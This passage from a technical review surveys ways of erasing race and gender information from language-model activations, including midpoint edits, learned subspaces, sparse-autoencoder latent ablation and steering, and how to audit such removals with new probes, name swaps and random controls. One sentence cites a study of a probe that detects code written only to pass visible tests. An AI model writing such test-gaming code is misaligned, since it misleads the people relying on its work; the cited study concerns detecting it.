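The remaining gaps were below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. The edit also worked on résumés with no names, where college affiliation was the only hint of race, although the directions came from scenarios that signalled race in other ways. This suggests the directions capture more than a list of names.

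The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU | Acceptance rate, simple setting | Acceptance rate, realistic setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

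Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If the race and gender gaps were both 12 points and added together, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would increase the average by only 12 points. The edit must also have made this model more lenient in general, so an employer would need to readjust its selection threshold.

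In preliminary tests, setting the components to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Gemma-3's activations are unusually large, which fits the earlier argument that zero can lie far outside a model's normal range. Dividing by the standard deviations also reduced the loss on MMLU for these models.

Because of that division, the edit no longer follows the mean difference exactly, so the two groups' average activations remain different. If the mean difference is (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 4, the edit leaves a difference of (−0.35, 1.41), about half the original length. A new probe could still detect race or gender from this difference, so the edit equalises outcomes without achieving linear guardedness. This is consistent with the authors' stated goal.

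Karvonen and Marks compared their method with the four instructions and, in the preliminary tests, with zeroing. They did not run INLP, LEACE or an ablation of SAE latents on these decisions. Their method gives every token in a prompt the label of the person the prompt describes, and LEACE could use the same labels. They nevertheless argue that older erasure methods are hard to apply to modern language models because labels for individual tokens are often missing.

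A control that edited an unrelated direction would also have been useful. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that adding or subtracting a direction for expertise noticeably changed hiring rates in every model tested. Edits unrelated to race can evidently change hiring decisions, and a large change in the overall hiring rate can by itself shrink the gap between groups. This is unlikely to explain the result for Gemma-2 27B, because its acceptance rate barely changed.

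All of these edits require access to the model's activations, so an employer who uses GPT-4o through its public interface can change the prompt but can't apply the edits.

### Editing two overlapping directions

Karvonen and Marks subtract the race and gender corrections at the same time. Unless the two directions are perpendicular, each correction also changes the component along the other direction.

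Let c be the cosine between the two unit-length directions. Suppose an activation's race component is a units above its midpoint and its gender component is e units above. The edit subtracts a units of the race direction and e units of the gender direction, but the second subtraction also lowers the race component by c·e. The results are

race component = race midpoint − c·e

gender component = gender midpoint − c·a

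If c = 0.2 and the gender component is 3 units above the midpoint for a woman and 3 below for a man, the edit leaves the woman's race component 0.6 below the midpoint and the man's 0.6 above. The race component then contains information about gender, so the edit could cause a later layer that uses the race direction to treat women and men differently.

Solving for both corrections together puts the race and gender components exactly at their midpoints. The solution subtracts (a − c·e)/(1 − c²) units of the race direction and (e − c·a)/(1 − c²) units of the gender direction. Editing race first and gender second doesn't work, because the gender edit changes the race component again.

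The problem is probably small in this experiment. If the directions barely change between layers, repeating the edit at the next layer multiplies the leftover deviation by c again, apart from whatever that layer adds. The low gaps for both race and gender also suggest that little interference remained. The problem would matter more when editing only one layer, or many attributes at once.

### A learned race subspace that transferred poorly

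The choice of synthetic scenarios was partly a response to *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, in which Nguyen and Tan (2025) found that an edit fitted on one prompt format could fail on another.

They invented applicants to 20 universities and 40 jobs, with Asian, Black, Latino or White names, and asked two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, to accept or reject them. For each set of qualifications, they took the standard deviation of the decisions across the four races, with acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. Their BiasScore is the average of these values times 100. The score is 0 if race never changes a decision, and 50 if every set of qualifications is accepted for two races and rejected for the other two.

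Gemma's average score on admissions was 13.5. A profile scores 0 if its four decisions are the same and 43 or 50 if they differ, so between 27% and 31% of profiles received different decisions. Some of these differences may be due to the individual names rather than race, since two White names could also lead to different decisions.

Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search to find where Gemma represents race. The method learns a subspace, a set of directions, by replacing the part of one applicant's activations that lies in it with the corresponding part of another applicant's. The subspace is trained so that, after the swap, the model makes the same decision as when it is given the first applicant's qualifications with the second applicant's name.

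The best subspace for Gemma had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. At the last token of the prompt, it passed the swap test 85% of the time for admissions and 84% for hiring, where chance is about 50%. The researchers then either replaced the part of each activation in this subspace with its average over applicants of all races or removed it.

| Gemma 2B | Admissions: BiasScore | Admissions: accepted | Hiring: BiasScore | Hiring: accepted |
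|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 13.5 | 55% | 8.6 | 64% |
| Prompt: "Do not discriminate…" | 19.6 | 30% | 20.3 | 44% |
| Race subspace averaged | 5.8 | 60% | 5.3 | 67% |
| Race subspace removed | 2.6 | 63% | 0 | 0% |
| Whole activation averaged | 11.9 | 55% | 29.3 | 41% |
| Random subspace removed | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

A bias score of 0 does not show that a model is unbiased if it rejects everyone. Averaging was the only edit that reduced bias on both tasks and left the model usable. As with Gemma-3, replacing a value with a typical one was safer than setting it to zero.

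Averaging the whole activation across applicants hardly changed the BiasScore for admissions, even though it removes all differences between applicants at that token and layer. The later layers must have retrieved the names from earlier tokens, unless the averages differed between batches of applicants.

LLaMA was harder to debias. Averaging reduced its BiasScore on admissions from 14.2 to 9.6, but Asian applicants, whom the model had favoured, now had the lowest acceptance rate. On hiring, the score rose from 26.8 to 37.8.

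Next, Nguyen and Tan took the subspace learned on Gemma's admissions decisions and applied it elsewhere:

- On hiring decisions, the BiasScore fell from 7.3 to 2.7, and acceptance rose by 4 points.
- On admissions prompts with the profile in a bulleted list, acceptance collapsed from 41% to 4%.
- On prompts that stated the applicant's race, the score fell from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the whole activation did almost as well (5.1).

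Even the success on hiring is less impressive than it looks, because removing a random subspace lowered the score to 4.0, achieving 72% of the improvement. The same control made Gemma reject everyone when applied one layer later, so a single random subspace is an unreliable baseline.

Transfer in the opposite direction worked better. A subspace learned on bulleted lists lowered the score on ordinary text from 10.9 to 6.4 and changed acceptance by only 2 points. None of the transfers to new settings worked for LLaMA.

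Karvonen and Marks got much better transfer, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show why. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, removed one direction per attribute instead of 500, and edited every token and layer. The 500 directions cover a quarter of the activation, so they probably contain much besides race, such as information about how the prompt presents the profile. Running both edits on one model would test whether removing this extra information makes transfer worse.

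### Steering latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early study of how SAE latents affect a model's own answers, added latents instead of removing them. The researchers chose 29 latents related to social bias and political ideology from the millions they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. They added each latent's direction to the activations at strengths between −20 and 20 and measured the effect on several tests, including BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that show whether a model relies on stereotypes about the people in a short story.

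Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on general knowledge, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range for all 29 latents. Increasing the strength of a latent labeled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The label describes the text that activates the latent, and it did not reliably predict how the latent would affect answers.

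The most useful latents weren't specifically about gender or race. Turning up one for "Multiple perspectives and balance" reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%. Turning up one for neutrality also reduced bias in all nine categories, with a slight loss of accuracy. The model might score lower partly because it declines more often to choose between two people, so a lower score alone doesn't establish that its stereotypes have weakened.

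Anthropic did not compare these latents with directions computed from labelled examples. In a small test on political questions, prompts had effects about as strong and as specific as steering. The study provides little evidence about removal, because steering adds a constant, which leaves the difference between two groups intact.

### Race latents in clinical decisions

Ahsan and Wallace tested ablation, with mixed results. They first asked two Gemma-2 models to invent patients with a given medical condition and counted how many were Black. Then they ablated the single latent most predictive of Black patients. As a baseline, they left the model unchanged and added a request to the prompt to avoid demographics based only on stereotypes.

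| Condition | Original | With the request | Latent ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (Gemma-2-2B) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension (Gemma-2-2B) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (Gemma-2-9B) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation lowered the share by 34 points on average, and the request lowered it by 18. This was a favourable test for the latent, because the researchers had picked conditions on which it activates strongly. Fibroids are more common among Black women, so the right share isn't obvious and a lower figure isn't always better. Part of the change could also come from replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction.

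In the four more realistic tasks, the model had to answer yes or no about a particular patient. For three of them, it judged from hospital notes whether the patient was at risk of one of the conditions above. The fourth, Q-Pain, describes patients who should all receive pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace made two versions of every case, identical except for the patient's stated race, and then ablated all the race latents they had found.

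The racial gap measures bias by comparing a model's scores for "yes" and "no" on Black and White versions of the same prompt. It is the "yes" score minus the "no" score for the Black version, minus the same difference for the White version. A gap of 0.2 would move a model from a 50% to a 55% probability of "yes", but it would have little effect when one answer already scores much higher than the other.

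| Task | Model | Racial gap before ablation | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 0.15 | none |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 0.18 | smaller by 0.03 |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | smaller by 0.05 |
| Q-Pain | Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | none |
| Q-Pain | Gemma-2-9B | −0.20 | none |

On Q-Pain, the smaller model leaned towards giving medication to Black patients, while the larger one leaned against it.

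These gaps are better evidence of failure than the earlier figure, a change of at most 2.9% in the model's lean. Most of that lean comes from the patient's medical details, so an edit that removed the whole racial gap might still change the lean very little.

Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better than ablation. It significantly reduced the gap in four of the five cases, though for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and pushed the model towards answering "yes" for White patients.

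The failure is surprising because the notes stated the patient's race explicitly, in words that activate the main latent. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more dispersed in complex tasks and entangled with clinical concepts. Another possibility is that earlier layers had already copied the information to other tokens, in a form that the chosen latents don't capture. Ahsan and Wallace did not run a linear edit, which could have helped show whether the latents were poorly chosen or any edit at those layers would have the same problem.

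### Stereotypes about professions and recognition of names

Shan and Mueller asked whether a model can lose its stereotypes and still recognise whether a name is usually a woman's or a man's. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or professions and told it to write a race or a gender next to each. For names, there is an expected answer, so they measured accuracy. For professions, they measured how far the labels were from an even split, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

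KL = sum over labels of P(label) · log[P(label) / R(label)]

P is how often the model gives each label to a profession, and R is an even split across the labels. The result is 0 if the model gives every label equally often, and it grows as the model gives one label more often than the others.

They zeroed the top 100 latents in each layer, thousands in total. The table covers latents chosen on the name task, either by their estimated effect on the output or by their correlation with the label.

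| Latents ablated | Race: name accuracy | Race: profession KL | Gender: name accuracy | Gender: profession KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Largest effects | 92.9% | 0.599 | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Strongest correlations | 95.2% | 1.125 | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| On both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 | 87.5% | 0.688 |
| Largest effects only | 93.1% | 0.615 | 88.1% | 0.638 |

Ablating the latents with the largest effects reduced the race measure by 34% and lowered accuracy on names by 2 points. Ablating latents chosen by correlation made race stereotypes worse, and ablating those on both lists nearly doubled the race measure. This supports the earlier point that a latent can detect a group without causing the model's stereotypes about it.

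Three of the 41 professions account for almost all of the 6% reduction in KL for gender. KL fell by 0.59 for cooks and by 0.54 for both chief executives and supervisors. Together, these changes lowered the average by 0.041, and the total drop was from 0.686 to 0.644. Most professions didn't change at all. For race, more professions improved, but KL rose for janitors and carpenters.

The prompt forces the model to pick a race for "engineer", where no answer is right, so a high score on this measure doesn't always reflect harmful behaviour. A lower score isn't always an improvement either, since a model that picked at random would score perfectly. Accuracy on names is a useful check against this because a badly damaged model would fail there. Perplexity was another check, and it rose by 3.4% after the race ablation but by 70.5% after the ablation of latents chosen for gender and professions.

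The race result also depended on the format. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, every race ablation increased bias and lowered accuracy on names. Like Nguyen and Tan's subspace, the chosen latents seem partly specific to one kind of prompt.

No single way of choosing latents worked for every attribute, either. On a related task about the education that professions require, choosing the latents with the largest effects raised the KL by 75.5%, because the model began to output "Bachelor" for nearly everything. Choosing latents by correlation lowered the KL by 30.7%.

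Many of the latents with the largest effects fire on dates, numbers, program code or technical writing. Shan and Mueller interpret these latents as signs of formality, which the model associates with competence and, through competence, with race and gender. The latents might instead help the model produce a list in the required format. Ablating randomly chosen latents with similar activity would help distinguish between these explanations, but the study includes only the four selection methods, without a prompting baseline or a linear edit.

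The same gap affects their test on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun goes against the majority gender of the occupation. Ablating the latents with the largest effects raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%, even though the latents were not chosen for this task. But the other three selections reached 78.3% to 78.9%, so it hardly mattered which selection was used, and random latents might have done well too.

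Shan and Mueller could not repeat the ablations on Llama models, because the estimated effects of the latents in the available SAEs were zero or too small to use. Mean differences can be computed without an SAE.

### Latents and linear edits on the same decisions

None of these studies debiases the same decisions with both latents and a linear direction.

| Study | Decisions | Edit | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
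| Karvonen and Marks | Interviews | Race and gender directions set to midpoint | Four prompts; zeroing in preliminary tests |
| Nguyen and Tan | Admissions and hiring | Learned race subspace averaged or removed | Six prompts; random subspace; whole activation averaged |
| Anthropic | Multiple-choice questions | Latents added | A few prompts, on political topics |
| Ahsan and Wallace | Invented patients; clinical yes/no questions | Race latents zeroed | One prompt for each kind of task |
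| Shan and Mueller | Labels for names and professions | Latents zeroed | Other ways of choosing latents |

Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study comes closest to a direct test. They found that adding a strongly amplified mean difference between Black and White names could reverse Gemma-3-12B's decisions. They also used a control that the hiring studies lack, the mean difference between two sets of names from the same racial group. This difference was much smaller and reversed far fewer decisions, so the effect doesn't come from just any difference between names.

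Using the same applications, the researchers searched SAEs at four layers for latents whose activation differed by race after accounting for income, credit score and other details. The latents they found had no recognisable connection to race. The researchers suggest that the model spreads race over many latents, or that dictionaries of about 16,000 latents are too small.

This is evidence that a labelled direction can find a signal that a search for individual latents misses. It doesn't show which method debiases better, because the model's approval rates were already equal and Tripathy and Buckmann did not ablate any latents. For their steering experiments, they computed the direction from the last token of the prompt. If they also searched for latents at that token, they would have missed any that fire only on the name.

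The midpoint edit beat prompts in hiring, and a prompt beat latents in the clinical tasks, but these results don't show that the midpoint edit beats latents. Prompting is the only baseline that several of the studies share, and its strength varies too much to support that comparison. The same four instructions nearly eliminated the gap in Karvonen and Marks's simple setting but failed once the setting included a company description. In Nguyen and Tan's experiments, similar instructions made Gemma reject nearly everyone.

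The measures aren't interchangeable either. A racial gap of 0.2 in the clinical scores could change many decisions or none, depending on how many cases are close to the threshold. A 34% fall in KL can't be used to infer a change in interview rates. Even the BiasScore and the gap in interview rates can give different results, because the BiasScore counts changes in both directions, while opposite changes cancel out in the gap.

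Where the researchers intervened may matter as much as whether they edited latents or directions. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer. Ahsan and Wallace ablated latents at one layer, or at most five, and had little success. A useful first experiment would apply the midpoint edit to the clinical questions at those same layers. If it also failed, the number of layers would be the more likely explanation for the weak clinical results. If it closed the gap, the chosen latents must have missed information about race that the model was using.

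Gemma-2-9B would suit a fuller comparison because it has public SAEs for every layer. Researchers could run it on Karvonen and Marks's résumés, use the same synthetic scenarios to compute the directions and choose the latents, and apply both edits at the same layers and tokens. Editing random directions and random latents as controls would show how much of any improvement is specific to race or gender.

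## Checking that the removal worked

A full audit of a removal takes six steps. The first three test for gender or race information in the activations, so someone who cares only about a model's decisions can start at the fourth.

1. Train a new linear probe for the attribute on the edited activations, and score it on people who played no part in fitting the eraser or the probe.
2. Repeat this with nonlinear probes.
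3. Repeat both within each occupation.
4. Swap the demographic cue in the input and compare the decisions.
5. Check whether the bias score fell for some other reason, such as the model declining to answer.
6. Measure what else the model lost, and compare the result with editing random directions or random latents.

### A new linear probe on new people

LEACE makes the group averages equal on the examples used to fit it. A linear probe trained and scored on those same examples is therefore guaranteed to score at chance. This confirms that the code works but doesn't test the removal on new data.

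*Erasing the Wrong Thing* measured how much the choice of test matters. It used activations from four image models on CelebA, a collection of face photographs with labels such as "smiling". For each of 85 pairs of labels, LEACE erased one label and the other served as the task. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance.

| Probe for the erased label | AUROC after LEACE |
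|---|---|
| Linear, scored on the fitting data | 0.50 |
| Linear, scored on new people | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Nonlinear, scored on new people | 0.86 to 0.90 |

The small excess in the second row is mostly sampling error. It shrinks as the number of fitting examples grows relative to the number of entries in an activation. The paper fitted the eraser on one set of people, trained the probes on a second and scored them on a third. Using three separate sets is a good default for text too.

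A new probe has to be trained on the edited activations, because an edit can break the old probe without removing any information. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) projected out the directions that distinguish the language of a mathematics problem. The original probe's accuracy often dropped sharply, but a retrained probe's accuracy stayed above 99.7% at every layer and strength tested.

The probe used for the check also has to read the activation that the rest of the system will use. With an SAE, an auditor could easily probe the reconstruction instead. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ablated latents aligned with a probe that detects code written only to pass the visible tests. The ablation flipped about a third of the probe's predictions when the probe read the SAE's reconstruction, but almost none when it read the full activation.

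### Nonlinear probes

Linear guardedness does not protect against a nonlinear probe. The best-known early warning was *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg. They found that in word vectors debiased by two published methods, words with similar gender associations still clustered together, so a nonlinear classifier could recover the associations. A year earlier, Yanai Elazar and Goldberg had reported a similar problem with networks trained to hide demographic attributes.

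*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested LEACE on biographies, using activations from the middle layer of 13 language models with up to 27 billion parameters. After erasure, a small neural network trained to predict gender was right 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 53.9% for the best constant guess. Its accuracy ranged from 53.9% for one Gemma model to 88.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. INLP did little better on that Llama model, where gender could still be predicted with 85.6% accuracy.

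Several newer methods also try to defeat nonlinear probes. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of activations, not just the average, look the same for both groups. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The version that works best applies a form of LEACE first.

MANCE moves activations in small steps over 60 rounds. In each round, it uses a nonlinear gender probe, retrained every eight rounds, to find the direction in which to move each activation. It moves activations only along directions in which similar unedited activations vary, on the theory that this does less damage to other information. The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and then removes the two directions along which the groups' variances differ most.

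In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to turn each activation into a new vector, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from that vector and the person's gender. They penalise any statistical dependence between the new vector and gender. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder can leave it out and keep everything else.

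The table compares these methods on BERT's activations for biographies. Each of the two papers used its own probes and settings, so small differences between their results mean little. FaRM and KRaM are older nonlinear erasure methods.

| Method | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on occupation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
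| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

Earlier methods of hiding gender from nonlinear probes reduced accuracy at predicting occupation by about 25 points. The newest method reduces it by about six.

Removing the dialect label from tweets reduced accuracy on the main task less. Saillenfest and Lemberger report that FaRM and KRaM cut accuracy on dialect from 88.0% to 53.7% and accuracy on mood by only two points. LEOPARD did worse on both, leaving dialect accuracy at 57.2% and lowering mood accuracy by almost six points. This version of the dataset has equal numbers of happy and sad tweets in each dialect, so a perfect eraser could keep all the information about mood, whereas some loss is unavoidable in the biographies.

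### A probe at chance may be a weak probe

Averaged over the 13 models, MANCE++ lowered accuracy at predicting gender to 53.9%, the same as a constant guess, and lowered accuracy at predicting occupation by 1.4 points. LEACE left accuracy on occupation unchanged, but gender could still be predicted with 74.3% accuracy. Across three concepts (gender, safety of answers and flattery of the user), with at most five points of task accuracy lost, accuracy at predicting the concept averaged 18.6 points above a constant guess after LEACE, 13.7 after INLP and zero after MANCE++.

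The gender probe scored 53.9% after the removal, but it probably missed information that was still there. Nurses are nearly 5% of the biographies, and about 91% of them are women. Guessing "woman" for every nurse and "man" for everyone else would be right about 58% of the time, or 57% if only four in five nurses could be recognised. If accuracy on occupation barely fell, most nurses should still be recognisable, and a good gender probe should reach at least 57%.

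Another of the paper's results supports this. On Gemma-3-12B, the probe scored 53.9% after LEACE and 60.6% after LEACE plus the removal of two further directions. Removing more can't add information about gender, so the probe must have failed to learn after LEACE alone. Avitan and colleagues trained it for at most 200 steps and allowed it to stop early. They also used the test data to choose the best round for each model, which makes every iterative method look better than it is.

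MANCE++ still looks much better than LEACE, since all the methods were tested with the same probe. But stronger probes are needed to check the claim that it reaches chance. An audit would train several kinds, such as larger networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and tune each on separate validation data. It would also compare the best result with how well occupation alone predicts the protected attribute. If the best probe scores below that level while occupation is still easy to predict from the edited representations, the probes need to be improved.

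An outside test suggests LEOPARD's results may not carry over to other data either. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested LEOPARD on chest X-rays in an exploratory study with a single random seed. Probes recovered demographic information with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88 after LEOPARD, compared with 0.96 after LEACE and 0.96 with no erasure.

### Probes within each occupation

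An audit that pools people from all occupations mixes the information about gender that comes from occupation, wherever the two are correlated, with whatever the activation reveals about gender among people with the same job. If the system is supposed to have access to occupation, only the second is a leak.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses a conditional AUROC, which can separate gender information from occupation information in biographies. One would compute the AUROC for gender within each occupation, then average these values, weighting each occupation by its number of women multiplied by its number of men. The probe receives the occupation as an extra input. A result of 0.5 means that the activation doesn't help this probe predict gender beyond what the occupation already provides.

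On CelebA, the conditional AUROC after LEACE was 0.86 to 0.90. The paper measures leakage as the excess of this AUROC over 0.5, and by that measure LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original leakage, depending on the image model. Almost all of the remaining leakage was nonlinear. For one of the models, a linear probe given the task label reached only 0.58.

After LEACE was used to erase the presence of a chest tube from chest radiograph embeddings, a probe could still identify the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. An audit that doesn't account for diagnosis could miss this remaining information. The best probe that saw only the embeddings reached 0.804 after erasure, which is lower than the 0.886 obtained by knowing only whether a lung has collapsed, so the embeddings could appear to add nothing to the diagnosis.

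The usual audit would also have ranked the two erasure methods wrongly. Over all patients, the tube was easier to predict after task-conditional LEACE (0.857) than after LEACE (0.804), but within each diagnosis the two were nearly equal (0.767 and 0.771). The overall difference arose because task-conditional LEACE kept the link between diagnosis and treatment, which any useful embedding must keep.

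A third method, which uses each patient's label to subtract the overall mean difference, was worse than no erasure. It raised a neural network's conditional AUROC by 0.07 to 0.14.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that nonlinear erasers also face the conflict between equality overall and equality within each task group. If task and attribute are correlated, activations that are fully independent of the attribute but still contain information about the task must also contain information about the attribute within some task group. Even a perfect version of MANCE or LEOPARD would therefore fail this test on biographies unless it also erased occupation.

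The test needs enough people in every group. Each test set of radiographs had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, so the results for that group are imprecise. Results for rare combinations of gender and occupation will be imprecise for the same reason. An average over 28 occupations can also hide an occupation where gender is still obvious. The results are worth reporting separately for each occupation, with the number of women and men in it.

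### Swapping the demographic cue

In the fourth step, the auditor checks the edited model's decisions instead of its activations. The auditor runs the model on pairs of inputs that differ only in the cue, such as a name, and records the difference in acceptance rates and the share of decisions that changed in either direction. Pairs of names from the same group provide a baseline, since some decisions change with any change of name.

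The number of pairs limits what the test can detect. If 5% of decisions change, with either direction equally likely, the standard error of the difference in rates is √(0.05/n) for n pairs. With 1,000 pairs this is 0.7 points, so a remaining gap of one point would be indistinguishable from zero.

A test that swaps only names can also miss a stronger cue. *It's How You Ask* (2026) studied messages that varied in the name signed at the end and in whether the writing style was more typical of women or of men. Linear probes identified the gender of the name with at most 71.7% accuracy, but the style with 98.8%. An edit could therefore stop a model from responding to names without changing how it responds to style. The audit should swap several cues, including some that the researchers didn't use to fit the edit. For example, Karvonen and Marks tested their edit on résumés in which college affiliation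 was the only cue to race.

### A bias score that falls because the model stops answering

BBQ, the set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, includes ambiguous questions where the right answer is that nobody can tell. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, point out that its score for these questions is a product of two quantities:

score = (share of questions on which the model picks a person) × (2s − 1)

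Here s is the share of those picks that fit the stereotype. The score therefore moves towards zero if the model picks people less often, even if its picks are as stereotyped as before. For BBQ questions whose text settles the answer, the score leaves out "unknown" answers, so it isn't scaled by how often the model picks a person.

Li and colleagues computed a direction in Qwen2.5-7B from stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, then subtracted the activations' components along it. The score on ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories of people, but the score on settled questions fell in only eight. The table shows three of the 11 categories. The column for stereotyping among picks gives 2s − 1, the ambiguous score divided by the share of questions on which the model picks a person.

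| Category | Picks a person | Ambiguous score | Stereotyping among picks | Score on settled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 85% → 49% | 0.075 → 0.072 | 0.09 → 0.15 | 0.017 → 0.075 |
| Gender identity | 61% → 36% | 0.078 → 0.006 | 0.13 → 0.02 | −0.021 → −0.028 |
| Race and ethnicity | 91% → 90% | 0.076 → 0.017 | 0.08 → 0.02 | −0.023 → −0.051 |

For religion, the model's picks became more stereotyped, but the score didn't show this because the model made fewer picks. For gender, fewer picks explain a little under half of the improvement. For race, they explain almost none of it, so the improvement on ambiguous questions was real. On settled questions, however, the score for race moved further below zero, in the direction opposite to the stereotype, so the lower score does not mean less bias.

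Answering "unknown" is a mistake when the text answers the question. Across six categories, the edit changed 20.8% of the answers to such questions to "unknown". For religion, it changed 83.2%, and accuracy fell from 48% to 8%.

Li and colleagues describe these results as a stress test. Their edit subtracted eight times the component along the direction, which reverses the component and makes it seven times as large, whereas an ordinary projection subtracts it once. Changes in how often the model answered explained more than half of the improvement in only 17% of the 99 combinations of settings, and the median share explained was 4%. The problem did not appear on Llama-3.2-3B. But checking for it only requires measuring the share of questions the model answers. That measurement would also help interpret the lower BBQ scores that Anthropic got by turning up a latent for neutrality.

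### Output that changes while knowledge remains

Ablating a latent can stop a model from producing something without removing the underlying knowledge. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) reports that ablating a single latent for French in Google's Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French output. The model could still understand French, and it did as well as before on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

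Earlier work drew stronger conclusions from such ablations. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that ablating a language's latents made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and had far less effect on other languages. It concluded that ablation can remove specific language capabilities. But predicting the next word of a French text is close to producing French, so this measure can't separate the ability to produce a language from the ability to understand it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that suppressing language latents changed how well Llama 3.2 1B predicted text but did not reliably change its accuracy on a multilingual reasoning task.

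Gender may not behave like French, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment, though it would be simple. After ablating gender latents, one could ask the model whether an applicant is a woman, or give it a task that requires this information, such as working out whom "she" refers to. If it still answers correctly, the ablation has changed what the model tends to write but left the information available for other decisions. That might be enough for an employer if the swap test shows no effect on hiring, but it would be wrong to say that the ablation removed information about the applicant's gender from the model.

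### Lost capability and random controls

The harm an edit does to general performance varies so much between models that results for one are a poor guide to another. At the same strength, Li and colleagues' edit cut Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score from 54.5% to 31.8% and raised its perplexity from 11.6 to 57.4, while Mistral-7B's perplexity rose only from 14.0 to 14.1 and its MMLU score went up by a point. Karvonen and Marks's midpoint edit was gentler, but its effect also varied, lowering one model's MMLU score by almost four points and another's by only 0.1.

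General tests can also miss a drop in performance on the task the model is used for. For a classifier, the relevant measure is its accuracy in predicting occupation, with and without retraining. For a hiring model, the relevant measures include the overall acceptance rate and how well the model still distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones.

A control shows whether the benefit comes from removing gender or from disturbing the model in general. The usual control removes the same number of random directions, but it is often too weak. In an activation with 4,096 entries, a random direction contains on average 1/4,096 of the variance, and the mean-difference direction may contain many times more. Removing a random direction then hardly changes anything, so nearly any other edit will look specific to gender by comparison.

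In *Beyond Accuracy*, removing random directions left the original language probe at 100% accuracy, but removing the directions of greatest variance greatly reduced its accuracy in most of the models, much as removing the language directions did. Those high-variance directions can be found without language labels. A convincing control therefore removes about as much variance as the edit does, as well as the same number of directions. For latents, the equivalent control ablates random latents that fire about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. Either control needs several random draws, because a single one can be misleading, as Nguyen and Tan's random race subspace was.

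### Latent ablation and the three probe tests

No published study appears to ablate gender or race latents in a language model and then train new linear and nonlinear probes on the edited activations, both overall and within each occupation. Work on SHIFT and on spurious correlation removal shows whether one classifier relies on gender, but not whether the activations still contain gender information.

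The closest test is on models that match images with text. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that fire on at least 90% of the examples of one group but not of any other, and switched off the strongest one for each group. Search results for descriptions of people became much more balanced. A measure of gender imbalance fell from 21.9 to 7.1 for one model on prompts built around adjectives. However, a classifier could predict gender from the SAE's output with 92.7% accuracy, and race with 62.6%, after the change.

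This is less damning than it sounds, because An and colleagues wanted to balance search results, not to hide gender. They ablated only one latent per group, then mixed the SAE's output with the original activation, which puts some of the gender information back. SHIFT ablated 55 latents, but ablating more units doesn't guarantee success. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tested a method that replaces the 100 most informative of the 512 entries in a face embedding. Linear probes for race, gender and age lost less than 1% of accuracy, and the race probe's accuracy stayed at about 71%, compared with 14.3% for guessing among seven categories. Individual entries are less specific than latents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

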